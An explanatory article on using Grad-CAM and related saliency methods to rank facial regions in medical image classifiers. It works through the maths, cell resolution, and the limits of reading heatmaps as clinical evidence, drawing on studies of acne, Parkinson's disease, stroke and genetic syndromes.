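# Grad-CAM rankings of facial regions in medical AI, and the limits of saliency maps

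## What a ranking of facial regions is and what it is taken to show

Some diseases change the face, and researchers train neural networks to recognise them from photographs. Such a network returns a diagnosis or a grade without giving reasons. To find out which parts of the face the output depends on, researchers compute a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each part of the image by its contribution to the output. They then produce a region ranking by ordering the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and forehead according to the heat over each. Researchers often make the heatmap with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, counts Grad-CAM among the most widely used explanation tools in medical AI and notes concerns about the fidelity and stability of such tools.

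For example, in *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM*, Zeng, Kalaycioglu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort photographs of faces into four grades of acne severity. They used 2,983 images from ACNE04, a public collection that dermatologists had graded by counting lesions. The network matched the dermatologists' grade on 93.5% of the 448 images kept out of training. The Grad-CAM maps most strongly highlighted the cheeks, the forehead and the skin around the mouth, where acne tends to cluster. They highlighted wide areas of skin in severe cases and often the few visible spots in mild ones. In the sampled images, they highlighted little of the hair or background.

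Zeng and colleagues conclude only that the maps are "plausibility evidence, not clinical proof". A map can highlight an irrelevant feature that happens to separate the grades in the training photographs. The maps are also coarse, and nobody has yet compared the highlighted areas with outlines of the actual lesions. Cheeks, forehead and chin make up most of the skin in a photograph of a face, so a network that graded acne by overall redness, or even by the lighting, might well have produced much the same map.

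Other papers make stronger claims about similar maps. *Automated Facial Pain Assessment Using Dual-Attention CNN* presents maps that highlight the mouth, eyes and forehead as "confirming clinically consistent and interpretable focus areas".

### From photograph to heatmap

A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. It slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Rather than being chosen by hand, the filters are adjusted during training until the network's outputs match the labels on the training photographs. The network can learn any pattern that helps with this, even one unrelated to the disease.

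The responses of one filter across the whole image form a grid of numbers called a feature map. This grid is much smaller by the last layers. In the acne network it is 7 by 7 for a photograph 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and an eye may fill little more than one cell.

The network uses its last feature maps to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The acne network has four logits, one per grade, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one. For one photograph of inflamed acne from outside the collection, the network assigned the most severe grade a probability of 95.8%.

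A gradient is the rate at which a logit would change if a number inside the network, such as one cell of a feature map, increased slightly. A positive gradient means that slightly more of the feature map's pattern in that place would raise the logit. Gradients describe only small changes, so removing a whole mouth or eye from the picture may have a quite different effect.

Grad-CAM uses the gradients of one logit to weight the feature maps, adds them together and keeps the positive part. Software then enlarges the resulting small grid to fit the photograph and colours it. Each map is therefore specific to one face and one answer, so the same face can have different maps for "severe" and "mild".

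Researchers draw such maps for many facial tasks besides acne. *Genetic syndromes screening by facial recognition technology* applies Grad-CAM to the faces of patients with Noonan syndrome and other inherited conditions. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) apply it to stroke in *Prediagnosis recognition of acute ischemic stroke by artificial intelligence from facial images*. Other groups have used it on photographs of autistic children, and the pain study uses it on expressions of pain.

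### From heatmap to clinical finding

Suppose a ranking puts the eyes first for Parkinson's disease. A doctor can learn something about patients from this only if four conditions hold, and each needs its own evidence. The map must accurately show which parts of the image the model relied on. The region score, which summarises the heat inside a region, must accurately represent the map. The model must be relying on effects of the disease rather than on an artefact, meaning a feature of the images that is associated with the diagnosis for some other reason, such as where the photographs came from. Finally, the region must contain a clinical sign, meaning a visible feature that clinicians can name or at least test for.

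It is hard to tell whether a map reflects its model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated identification of early to mid-stage Parkinson's disease*, trained five networks of different designs on the same photographs of patients and healthy people. In ResNet18 the heat lay mostly on the upper face above the nose, in MobileNetV3 around the eyes and the mouth, and in EfficientNetV2 on and around the nose. Yet ResNet18 and MobileNetV3 gave conflicting answers on only 16 of 1,200 test images. The two networks may have reached the same answers from different parts of the face, since a face holds a lot of overlapping information, or one of the maps may not reflect what its network used. The maps alone cannot show which explanation is right.

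In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay on explaining language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method has failed if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The assumption looks too strong for faces, but without it there is no obvious way to interpret the disagreement between the Parkinson's maps.

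Turning a heatmap into region scores involves choices unrelated to the disease. For example, adding up the heat in each region gives a cheek a higher score than an eye at the same intensity, because the cheek is larger. Zeng and colleagues judged the regions by looking at the heatmaps. In the stroke study, Wang and colleagues averaged the maps of four networks and excluded the maps of faces that the networks had misclassified.

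The stroke study also shows why artefacts matter. Its maps were hot between the eyebrows and on the upper nose, and a separate comparison of pixels found the centre of the face slightly bluer in stroke patients. The 185 patients in the training set all came from the emergency department of one Shanghai hospital, while the 551 people in the comparison group came partly from that hospital and partly from three others. A difference in cameras or lighting between hospitals could also shift the colour of a face, though it might not do so mainly at the centre. Even a map that reflected the network perfectly would be hot in the same place whether the colour difference came from stroke or from the cameras and lighting.

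Even with artefacts excluded, a heatmap shows where the model responded but not which feature it responded to. Heat on a cheek may come from redness, texture, the number of spots or the fat beneath the skin. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing programs and found interpretations that no evidence could have refuted. One explained heat over a diver by claiming that the program had mistaken the diver for an enemy.

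The same habit occurs with maps of faces. Yang and colleagues connect their maps with hypomimia, the loss of facial expression in Parkinson's disease, and cite reduced blinking and slower, smaller smiles. But blinks and smiles are movements, and the networks received still photographs of neutral faces, after the researchers had discarded any that showed a blink. The disease may well leave some trace in a still face, such as in the set of the lips, but the map does not show what that trace is. Researchers could also cite a Parkinson's sign for the eyes, the mouth or the middle of the face, so it is hard to think of a map of these photographs that would have counted against the interpretation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation is "still an empirical inference" and that skin texture or lighting may have influenced the regions.

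### Faithfulness and plausibility

These readings involve two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how far a saliency map reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how far the map agrees with what a human expert expects to see. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that either can occur without the other.

A program could colour the cheeks, forehead and chin red in any photograph without ever consulting the acne network. A dermatologist who saw its output beside a severe grade would find little to object to. The picture would be plausible but not at all faithful to the network, because retraining the network or replacing it with random guesses would not change the red patches.

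If a clinic photographed its severe cases in front of a blue curtain, a network could learn to grade severity by the curtain. A map with all its heat on the curtain would seem absurd to the same dermatologist, but it would accurately show what the network relied on. Zeng and colleagues rightly treat heat on hair or background as a warning, even when the grade is correct. The network may be relying on the wrong features, or the map may be inaccurate for a network that relies on the right features.

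Asking experts does not show whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Experts' judgement measures plausibility, even when it is expressed as a number. Some scores, for example, count how many of the important pixels fall inside an outline drawn by a person, and *EvalAttAI* (2023), a study of how to evaluate saliency maps, classes these as measures of plausibility. Zeng and colleagues propose comparing the heatmaps with lesion outlines drawn by dermatologists as a next step. This would measure agreement with dermatologists more precisely, which is worth doing, but it would not show what the network's grade depends on.

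Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so somebody will always find an input on which the explanation doesn't match what the model does. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. For a ranking of facial regions, the answer depends on what people use it for.

### Debugging, diagnosis and discovery

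The least demanding use is debugging. A developer checks the maps for heat in places where the disease cannot be, such as a curtain or a hospital label, and one well-confirmed case is enough to justify repairing the network. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by the machine-learning researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends explanations for this purpose, to audit and monitor medical systems and catch their flaws and biases. The maps need to be reasonably faithful, but they don't need to convince anyone. Heat in the wrong place is a reason to investigate, while a set of maps with no such heat rules out only faults that would show as heat outside the face, so a network that graded acne by skin tone would still pass.

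A doctor who uses a heatmap to support a diagnosis has one patient and one map. Zeng and colleagues provide clinicians with a program that shows the predicted grade, the probabilities and the heatmap in one window. An average over hundreds of faces is weak evidence that one patient's map is right, so this use requires evidence about single cases, and evidence that doctors decide better with the map than without it. Better decisions would still not prove that the map shows what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary text system whose heatmap marks random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this heatmap because marked meaningful words would indicate a correct answer, even though those words played no part in the model's decision.

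The danger is that a saliency map may persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* reviews a field where doctors can mark the lesion on the image. It recommends that developers compare explanations with experts' outlines of the lesion and test whether the explanations stay stable when the image changes slightly. It adds that explanations cannot replace a prospective clinical trial of the system.

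Proposing a new clinical sign is the most demanding use of a saliency map. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) separates auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and warns against conflating the two. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against what is already known. A scientist looking for something new has no known answer to check against and so has to trust the model, which Freiesleben and colleagues think is justified only after several rounds of auditing and improvement. Even then, the model reveals only associations, not causes, unless the scientist makes further assumptions. The plausibility of a new sign is also hard to judge, because experts have no settled expectations about a sign that nobody has described.

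*Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer* makes this sort of inference from only two people, one typical patient and one typical person without cancer. It applies a sharper variant of Grad-CAM to both, concludes that facial skin is the main feature distinguishing people with cancer, and connects this with the fatter look of the average patient's face.

Wang and colleagues have a better case for their claim that stroke patients' faces are bluer. Doctors already recognise facial asymmetry as a sign of stroke. *A systemic review of facial expression recognition (FER) in stroke* lists it among the early manifestations, and *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes one side of the face drooping. But the patients in the photographs had faces that looked normal to the naked eye, so the claim isn't weakened by the heatmap highlighting other areas. Wang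 and colleagues attribute the blue tint to reduced blood flow, and they offer evidence beyond the heatmap from following up people in the comparison group for about two years. Of 57 whom the network had wrongly classed as stroke patients, 3 went on to have a stroke, compared with 1 of 92 whom it had classed correctly. Four strokes are very few, and they bear on whether the network's score predicts stroke, which it could do without any blue tint. To establish that the tint is a sign of stroke, somebody would have to measure the colour directly in new patients and new controls, with the same camera in the same room.

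## Computing a Grad-CAM map of a face

Grad-CAM needs one run of the trained network and one partial run backwards to obtain the gradients, so a program can draw the map almost as soon as it has the diagnosis. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed the method on photographs of everyday objects, and it works in the same way on a face:

1. Choose a class, such as "severe acne", and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Run the photograph through the network and keep that layer's feature maps.
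2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the cells of each feature map. The average is that channel's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, cell by cell.
5. Set negative totals to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, interpolating between the cell centres, and rescale it so that the hottest point is 1.

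In symbols, let y be the logit, Aₖ(i, j) the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), and Z the number of cells. The weight of channel k is

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

and the value of each cell, before enlargement, is

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

In an invented example, a network's last layer divides a face into quarters and has two channels, one responding to red spots and the other to clear skin. The map is for the class "severe acne".

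| Quarter of the face | Spots: activation | Spots: gradient | Clear skin: activation | Clear skin: gradient | Weighted total | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Upper right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The spot gradients average 1 and the clear-skin gradients average −1, so each total is the spot activation minus the clear-skin activation. The upper left is hottest, and the lower right is half as hot. The lower left, where clear skin counts against severe acne, ends up at zero, the same as a quarter that had no effect on the network's output.

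Rescaling divides every value by 4, which removes information about the overall strength of the evidence. After rescaling, any map with a positive value has a maximum of 1, whether the evidence for the class was overwhelming or almost absent.

### Networks that end in average pooling

ResNet-50, a common choice for medical images, has a very simple ending. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its average. A single linear layer then multiplies the averages by fixed weights wₖ and adds them up, together with a constant b:

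y = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

For networks of this kind there was already an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had introduced a year earlier. CAM needs no gradients, because it takes its weights directly from the linear layer:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

CAM and Grad-CAM agree at the last layer of such a network. A cell affects the logit only through the average of its feature map, so the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell of channel k. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, so its weight for the channel is also wₖ/Z. Before negative totals are set to zero, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z, the number of cells, and rescaling removes that difference.

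Adding up the cells of this map gives Σᵢⱼ Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) = y − b, so the map splits the logit y, minus the constant b, among the cells. Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy.

Suppose the network pools the activations in the table and has linear weights of 4 for spots and −4 for clear skin, with no constant. The average activations are 2 and 1, so the logit is 8 − 4 = 4. The gradients are now 1 in every cell of the spot channel and −1 in every cell of the other. The totals are again 4, 1, −3 and 2, which add up to the logit. CAM would give 16, 4, −12 and 8, which is the same map multiplied by 4.

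Dropping the negative total breaks the sum, since the remaining cells add up to 7. The split also holds only at the layer that feeds the pooling, and only for the network that produced the map. In *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in the Wild*, Lian, Li and colleagues (2019) drew their CAM maps with a network that ended in pooling, but recognised emotions in faces with a network of a different design because it was more accurate. The maps describe the first network exactly, but may not describe the classifier at all.

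Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild several popular networks to give them the pooling ending and then retrain them, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM doesn't require this, because gradients can be computed whatever the network's ending. With other endings, however, the map no longer splits the logit exactly.

### What one cell covers

Even an exact split only assigns values to whole cells, which are large. For a 224-pixel photograph, ResNet-50 has the same 7-by-7 grid of 32-pixel cells as the acne network. Portrait painters treat a face as about five eye-widths across. If the face fills the width of the photograph, an open eye is therefore about 45 pixels wide and perhaps 18 high, an area of about 0.8 cells. The smooth outlines in a published heatmap come from interpolation between cells, so a blob that seems to follow the lower eyelid may be the blurred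 value of a single cell.

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested how well maps locate targets of this size. They trained a network to recognise brain tumours in MRI scans and compared the maps with outlines of the tumours. Pituitary tumours covered an average of 0.90 cells of the last layer's 8-by-8 grid. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of 300 scans, about as often as a point chosen at random would. For meningiomas, which covered about three cells, the figure was 46.9%.

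Size cannot be the whole explanation, because gliomas covered 2.5 cells and their figure was only 9.4%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network also uses changes in the tissue around a glioma, which lie outside the outline.

They propose, as a rule of thumb, that a target should cover at least four cells, two in each direction, before anyone relies on the last layer alone. Their geometric argument for this is loose, since a target one cell wide and one cell high already contains a cell centre wherever it lies. The measurements support the number better. On photographs of everyday objects, adding a finer layer stopped improving the concentration of heat on the target once the target covered somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. On a face, a cheek or a forehead may be that large. An eye isn't, and neither is an eye with its lid and brow if together they fill about two cells.

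Averaging the maps of many faces may not correct displaced heat. Researchers often align faces before training so that the eyes sit at the same height in each photograph. If the boundary between two rows of cells runs through the eyes of one face, it runs through the eyes of nearly all of them, and the same displacement remains in the average.

A cell also depends on far more of the photograph than its own square. The part of the input that can affect a cell is its receptive field, which grows with every layer. A filter three pixels wide has a receptive field three pixels wide. Adding a second such filter on top widens it to five pixels, or to seven if the first layer moves two pixels at a time. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated the receptive fields of well-known networks in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. ResNet-50's is 483 pixels wide, more than twice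 the width of the photograph, so even a corner cell can respond to any pixel of the face.

Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually influence the cell more than pixels at the edge, because they can affect it along many more paths through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in many cases the influence falls off in a bell shape. The effective receptive field, the part with appreciable influence, grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. They trained a network with 16 residual blocks, the same number as ResNet-50, to label street scenes. Its full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after.

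If a face network behaves similarly, a cell over the left eye responds to a patch two thirds as wide as the photograph, including the brow, the nose and some of the other eye. Heat there is still more likely to come from the eye than from the chin. But a network that compared the two corners of the mouth could do so in a cell between them, and the map would then be hot below the nose, where nothing is wrong. Some maps for Parkinson's disease and stroke are hottest in the middle of the face. The sign of disease may be there, or the network may be combining information from both sides in those cells.

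### When averaging misplaces the heat

Some networks give each cell of the last feature maps its own weight in the final layer instead of pooling the maps first, so the same pattern can count for a disease in one place and against it in another. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole feature map, so it can highlight places that such a network did not use, as Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

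Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 and a gradient of +1 at the eye, and an activation of 2 and a gradient of −1 at the mouth. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight and the map is blank, even though the network used both regions. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives +4 for the eye and −2 for the mouth.

HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, consists of these cell-by-cell products, added over the channels:

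H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j).

When a network ends in one linear layer, with or without pooling, that layer computes the logit by adding up the products and a constant. HiResCAM therefore splits the logit exactly, apart from that constant, in a wider class of networks than CAM does.

With the varied gradients in the table, HiResCAM gives 8, 2, −3 and 0, where Grad-CAM gave 4, 1, −3 and 2 before dropping the negative value. The lower right quarter contributes nothing to the logit of such a network, but Grad-CAM shows it at half the maximum heat because it multiplies the spots there by a weight that comes entirely from gradients in the upper half and the lower left of the face.

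To compare the two methods on real images, Draelos and Carin altered two standard networks to end in a linear layer without pooling, trained them on photographs of everyday objects, and showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. In pictures of dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM highlight. For potted plants, 22% called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 68% the HiResCAM highlight, so Grad-CAM does not always err in the same direction.

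Grad-CAM also overlapped somewhat better with the outlines of the objects, although HiResCAM is provably the accurate map for these networks. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object must never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. People found the Grad-CAM maps better focused, so the more plausible maps were less faithful to the networks.

The HiResCAM paper takes its medical examples from chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, the HiResCAM map highlighted the lungs, while the Grad-CAM map for the same network and scan highlighted the heart and body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map would suspect that the network was using a shortcut. These examples show that the mapping method can itself cause a map to highlight an absurd place, but two chosen examples do not show how often this happens.

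Whether any of this affects a map of a face depends on how the network ends:

- With pooling and one linear layer, as in ResNet-50, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are identical at the last layer. Switching between them there achieves nothing.
- With pooling and then several layers, as in the standard MobileNetV3, the gradient is still the same in every cell of a channel, so the averaging does no harm. The cells no longer add up to the logit, because the later layers are not linear.
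- With several fully connected layers and no pooling, as in VGG-16, the gradients vary from cell to cell and neither method has a guarantee.

If the maps came from the layers that feed the pooling, averaging cannot explain why ResNet18 and MobileNetV3 gave such different maps for Parkinson's disease.

Where there is no guarantee, the gradient describes only the effect of a slight change. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, which measures how much the score changes when each patch of an image is covered. Across 2,510 photographs of everyday objects, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The existing methods they tried had lower correlations, from 0.168 to 0.220, but 0.254 is still weak agreement for a method whose output people read as a ranking of regions.

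### SVD-Fusion CAM

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose SVD-Fusion CAM, which changes both the averaging and the choice of layer. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, and HiResCAM keeps the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to break the table into simple patterns, and keeps only the largest few. Each pattern combines one profile over the grid with one set of channel weights. The method then multiplies the simplified gradients by the activations, cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero as before.

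It does this for a late layer and for an earlier layer with a finer grid, then enlarges both maps and combines them. For the brain scans, the late layer's grid was 8 by 8 and the earlier layer's was 30 by 30. The two maps had equal weight, with three patterns from each layer.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the methods on 859 scans with tumours. They measured lift, which is the share of the map's heat inside the tumour divided by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. They also measured how often the hottest point lay inside the tumour.

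| Method | Lift, brain scans (median) | Hottest point inside, brain scans | Lift, everyday objects (median) | Hottest point inside, everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer only | 2.19 | 25.8% | 1.72 | 91.2% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement in placing the hottest point comes from the finer layer. The gain is much larger for tumours than for everyday objects, which filled 44% of the picture on average. Adding only a finer layer to a method that averages gradients made the brain maps slightly worse. The whole procedure took 3% longer than Grad-CAM.

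The result most relevant to faces is for pituitary tumours, where the share of hits rose from 1.3% with Grad-CAM to 27.7%. An eye of 45 by 18 pixels would cover about 13 cells of a 28-by-28 grid, similar to those tumours on the finer grid. The method might therefore well separate an eye from the brow above it. However, nobody has shown this on faces, and the tests covered only two networks of the same family.

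A better-placed map is also not necessarily more faithful to the network. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that their simplified gradients come closer to the true ones than any other table made from the same number of patterns, and that Grad-CAM's averages never come closer than the single largest pattern. But in their networks the largest pattern held only 30–35% of the gradients' squared size, and the first five together held 63–69%, so their method discards a good deal of what the network computed. HiResCAM keeps the true gradients and so has no such error.

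The tests that change the image also gave mixed results. When the researchers removed pixels from brain scans, starting with the hottest, the network's score fell more slowly with the two-layer map than with Grad-CAM or HiResCAM, which suggests that the two-layer map's hottest pixels mattered less. When they restored pixels in the same order, the two-layer map did best. They blame the first result on the unnatural images that removing pixels creates. This is possible, but the same objection applies to some extent to the second result.

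At the last layer of a ResNet, the new weighting gives the same result as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM because every cell of a channel has the same gradient. Any improvement would have to come from the earlier layer.

### Choices that change the map

Two researchers can correctly compute different Grad-CAM maps from the same network and photograph if they use different settings. Papers should report the settings below because any ranking of facial regions depends on all of them.

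Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing the map at the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to meaningful parts of objects and still preserve position. In their tests, the earlier the layer, the less accurately the map located objects. In a 200-layer ResNet, moving to a neighbouring layer usually changed the map little, with larger changes where the grid size changed. An earlier layer has smaller cells, but its map no longer splits the score exactly among them. Using the last convolution's output before its activation function, instead of after it, can also matter, because this puts a non-linear operation between the map and the pooling, and the gradients then differ from cell to cell.

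Another way to get a finer grid is to build it into the network. Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, so that its last grid was 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7. Its error in locating objects fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, but it classified them slightly less accurately.

A map depends on the class it is computed for. Zhou and colleagues drew maps of one photograph of a domed building for the network's top five predictions. The map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. In a face network with separate logits for "disease" and "healthy", the two maps can also differ without being opposites. If the network has a single output, low for healthy and high for disease, the map for "healthy" is computed by reversing the sign of the gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues use the same reversal to find regions that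 count against a class.

When the network misclassifies a face, the map for the predicted class shows which regions supported the error, and the map for the true class shows any regions that supported the correct answer. If a ranking for a group of patients uses the predicted classes, it will mix "disease" maps with "healthy" ones whenever the network has classified some of the patients as healthy.

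A Grad-CAM map for a class can look convincing even when the network assigns that class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals, although the network gave both classes a probability of practically zero. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a clearly highlighted area for "stroke" on a patient's face does not show that the network assigned stroke more than a negligible probability.

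**Logit or probability.** Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the logit, while Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues take the gradient of the probability. For a network with two logits, the gradient of the disease probability P is

P(1 − P) × (gradient of the disease logit − gradient of the healthy logit).

Suppose a cell over the nose adds 5 to both logits, perhaps because it responds to the presence of a face. The cell is hot in the logit map for "disease". It is blank in the probability map because adding the same amount to both logits leaves the diagnosis unchanged. The difference between the logits is the better target for finding what distinguishes patients from healthy people.

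The factor P(1 − P) is the same for every cell of one face, so rescaling removes it. If someone averages the maps of many faces without rescaling them, the factor makes a face with a probability of 0.6 count about 24 times as much as one with a probability of 0.99, other things being equal.

**Evidence against the class.** Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because, in a picture of several objects, these probably belong to something else. Keeping them raised the error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. Dropping them makes sense when the aim is to find a cat next to a dog, but in a photograph of one face, the negative cells may hold relevant findings, such as clear skin that counts against severe acne or an even smile that counts against a facial palsy. A network could classify a face as healthy mainly from the mouth, and the map for "disease" would leave the mouth blank.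 Keeping the signed totals, which are already computed, or drawing a second map of the negative ones avoids this.

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in their main layers. A common version cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. To apply Grad-CAM, researchers arrange the tokens of a late layer in a 14-by-14 grid and treat each position in a token's list as a channel.

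A transformer's grid is finer than ResNet-50's, but its cells correspond less closely to parts of the face. A transformer can pass information between any two patches from the first layer on, so a late token at the position of the eye may carry information about the chin. Many of these models also read the diagnosis from one extra token that stands for the whole image. In those models, the patch tokens have no effect on the logit after the last layer, so their gradients there are zero and researchers must use an earlier point in the network. Token values can also be negative, and a negative activation with a negative weight appears as heat. The exact split that holds for ResNet-50 does not apply to such a map, so researchers can only judge its faithfulness by testing it.

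## Turning the map into a ranking of regions

A Grad-CAM map has a value for every pixel of the photograph but doesn't identify which pixels belong to which facial region, such as the nose. To rank regions, researchers detect and align the face, divide it into regions, rescale the map, score each region, average over people and sort the results. Most of these steps involve a choice, and different choices can reverse the ranking even when the network and the photographs stay the same.

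### Dividing the face

Sümer, Waikel and colleagues (2023), in *Region-based Saliency Explanations on the Recognition of Facial Genetic Syndromes*, scored the eyes, nose and mouth of people with genetic conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell 11 syndromes from one another and from unaffected faces. Before training, software found each face and five points at the eyes, nose and mouth, then shifted, rotated and scaled the photograph to bring these points close to standard positions. This keeps the proportions of the face unchanged, which matters because unusual proportions are among the signs of many syndromes.

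The next step was face parsing, in which a second neural network labels every pixel as nose, upper lip, left eye, hair and so on. Pixels that share a label form a mask. Sümer and colleagues used a parser called FaRL and combined its labels into three non-overlapping regions.

A face parser's labels may not suit the disease being studied. One common set of 19 has separate labels for earrings and necklaces but only one for facial skin, so a ranking based on it cannot separate the cheeks from the forehead, which researchers studying acne would want to compare. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025) used these labels to analyze networks that identify people. In the ten people it describes, the skin label covered between 42% and 57% of the hottest pixels.

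Researchers can instead outline regions from facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, or use fixed patches. *Patch-based Automatic Rosacea Detection Using the ResNet Deep Learning Framework* (2025) aligns photographs by the eyes and crops patches of the forehead, the nose and each cheek. The patches vary in size, and some fit the region tightly while others include the surrounding skin. Fixed patches are easy to reproduce, but they cover different anatomy on a long face and a round one. A parser adapts to each face, but one trained on healthy faces may misplace the borders of a drooping eyelid or a twisted mouth, and those errors would be more common in patients than in controls.

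### Scoring a region

Sümer and colleagues first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range. Their region relevance score is then the sum of the heat inside the region's mask, divided by the area of the mask:

Cᵣ = Σₚ h(p) mᵣ(p) / Σₚ mᵣ(p).

Here h(p) is the rescaled heat at pixel p, and mᵣ(p) is 1 if the pixel belongs to region r and 0 otherwise. The score is the mean heat in the region.

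Rescaling removes the absolute size of the heat, so scores from two faces are not directly comparable. If the eyes score 0.6 on one face and 0.4 on another, they could still have added more to the logit on the second face if its hottest point was several times hotter before rescaling. Sümer and colleagues compare scores between patients and unaffected people. A difference between the groups shows that the heat has a different pattern, but not that the region contributed more to the output.

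Rescaling each face's map can change the order of the regions' mean scores for a group, even though it preserves their order within each face. Suppose the eyes and mouth have mean raw heats of 6 and 4 on a face whose hottest point is 10, and of 0.2 and 0.7 on a face whose hottest point is 1. The eyes rank first in the raw averages, by 3.1 to 2.35, but the mouth ranks first after rescaling, by 0.55 to 0.40. The first face dominates the raw average because its values are larger. Rescaling gives both faces equal weight, even if the evidence on the second is weak.

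Subtracting the lowest value makes little difference to Grad-CAM maps, because that value is usually 0. Some other methods produce negative values, so the subtraction gives a positive score to pixels that had no effect. On a map that ran from −1 to 1, such a pixel would score 0.5 after rescaling to the 0–1 range.

Dividing by area is another choice with large consequences. In this invented example, the mean and the total give opposite orders:

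| Region | Area (pixels) | Mean heat | Total heat | Rank by mean | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 400 | 0.50 | 200 | 3 | 1 |
| Mouth | 300 | 0.55 | 165 | 2 | 2 |
| Nose | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 1 | 3 |

Both orders are correct, but they measure different things. The total measures how much of the heat lies in a region. For a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, it also approximates the region's contribution to the logit, as long as the map keeps its negative values. The mean measures how concentrated the heat is. If the heat were the same everywhere, the regions would rank by size on their totals and tie on their means. A claim that a network relied mostly on the eyes therefore needs the total, while the mean is better for finding a small, intense sign. If a paper gives the areas as well as the means, readers can work out the totals.

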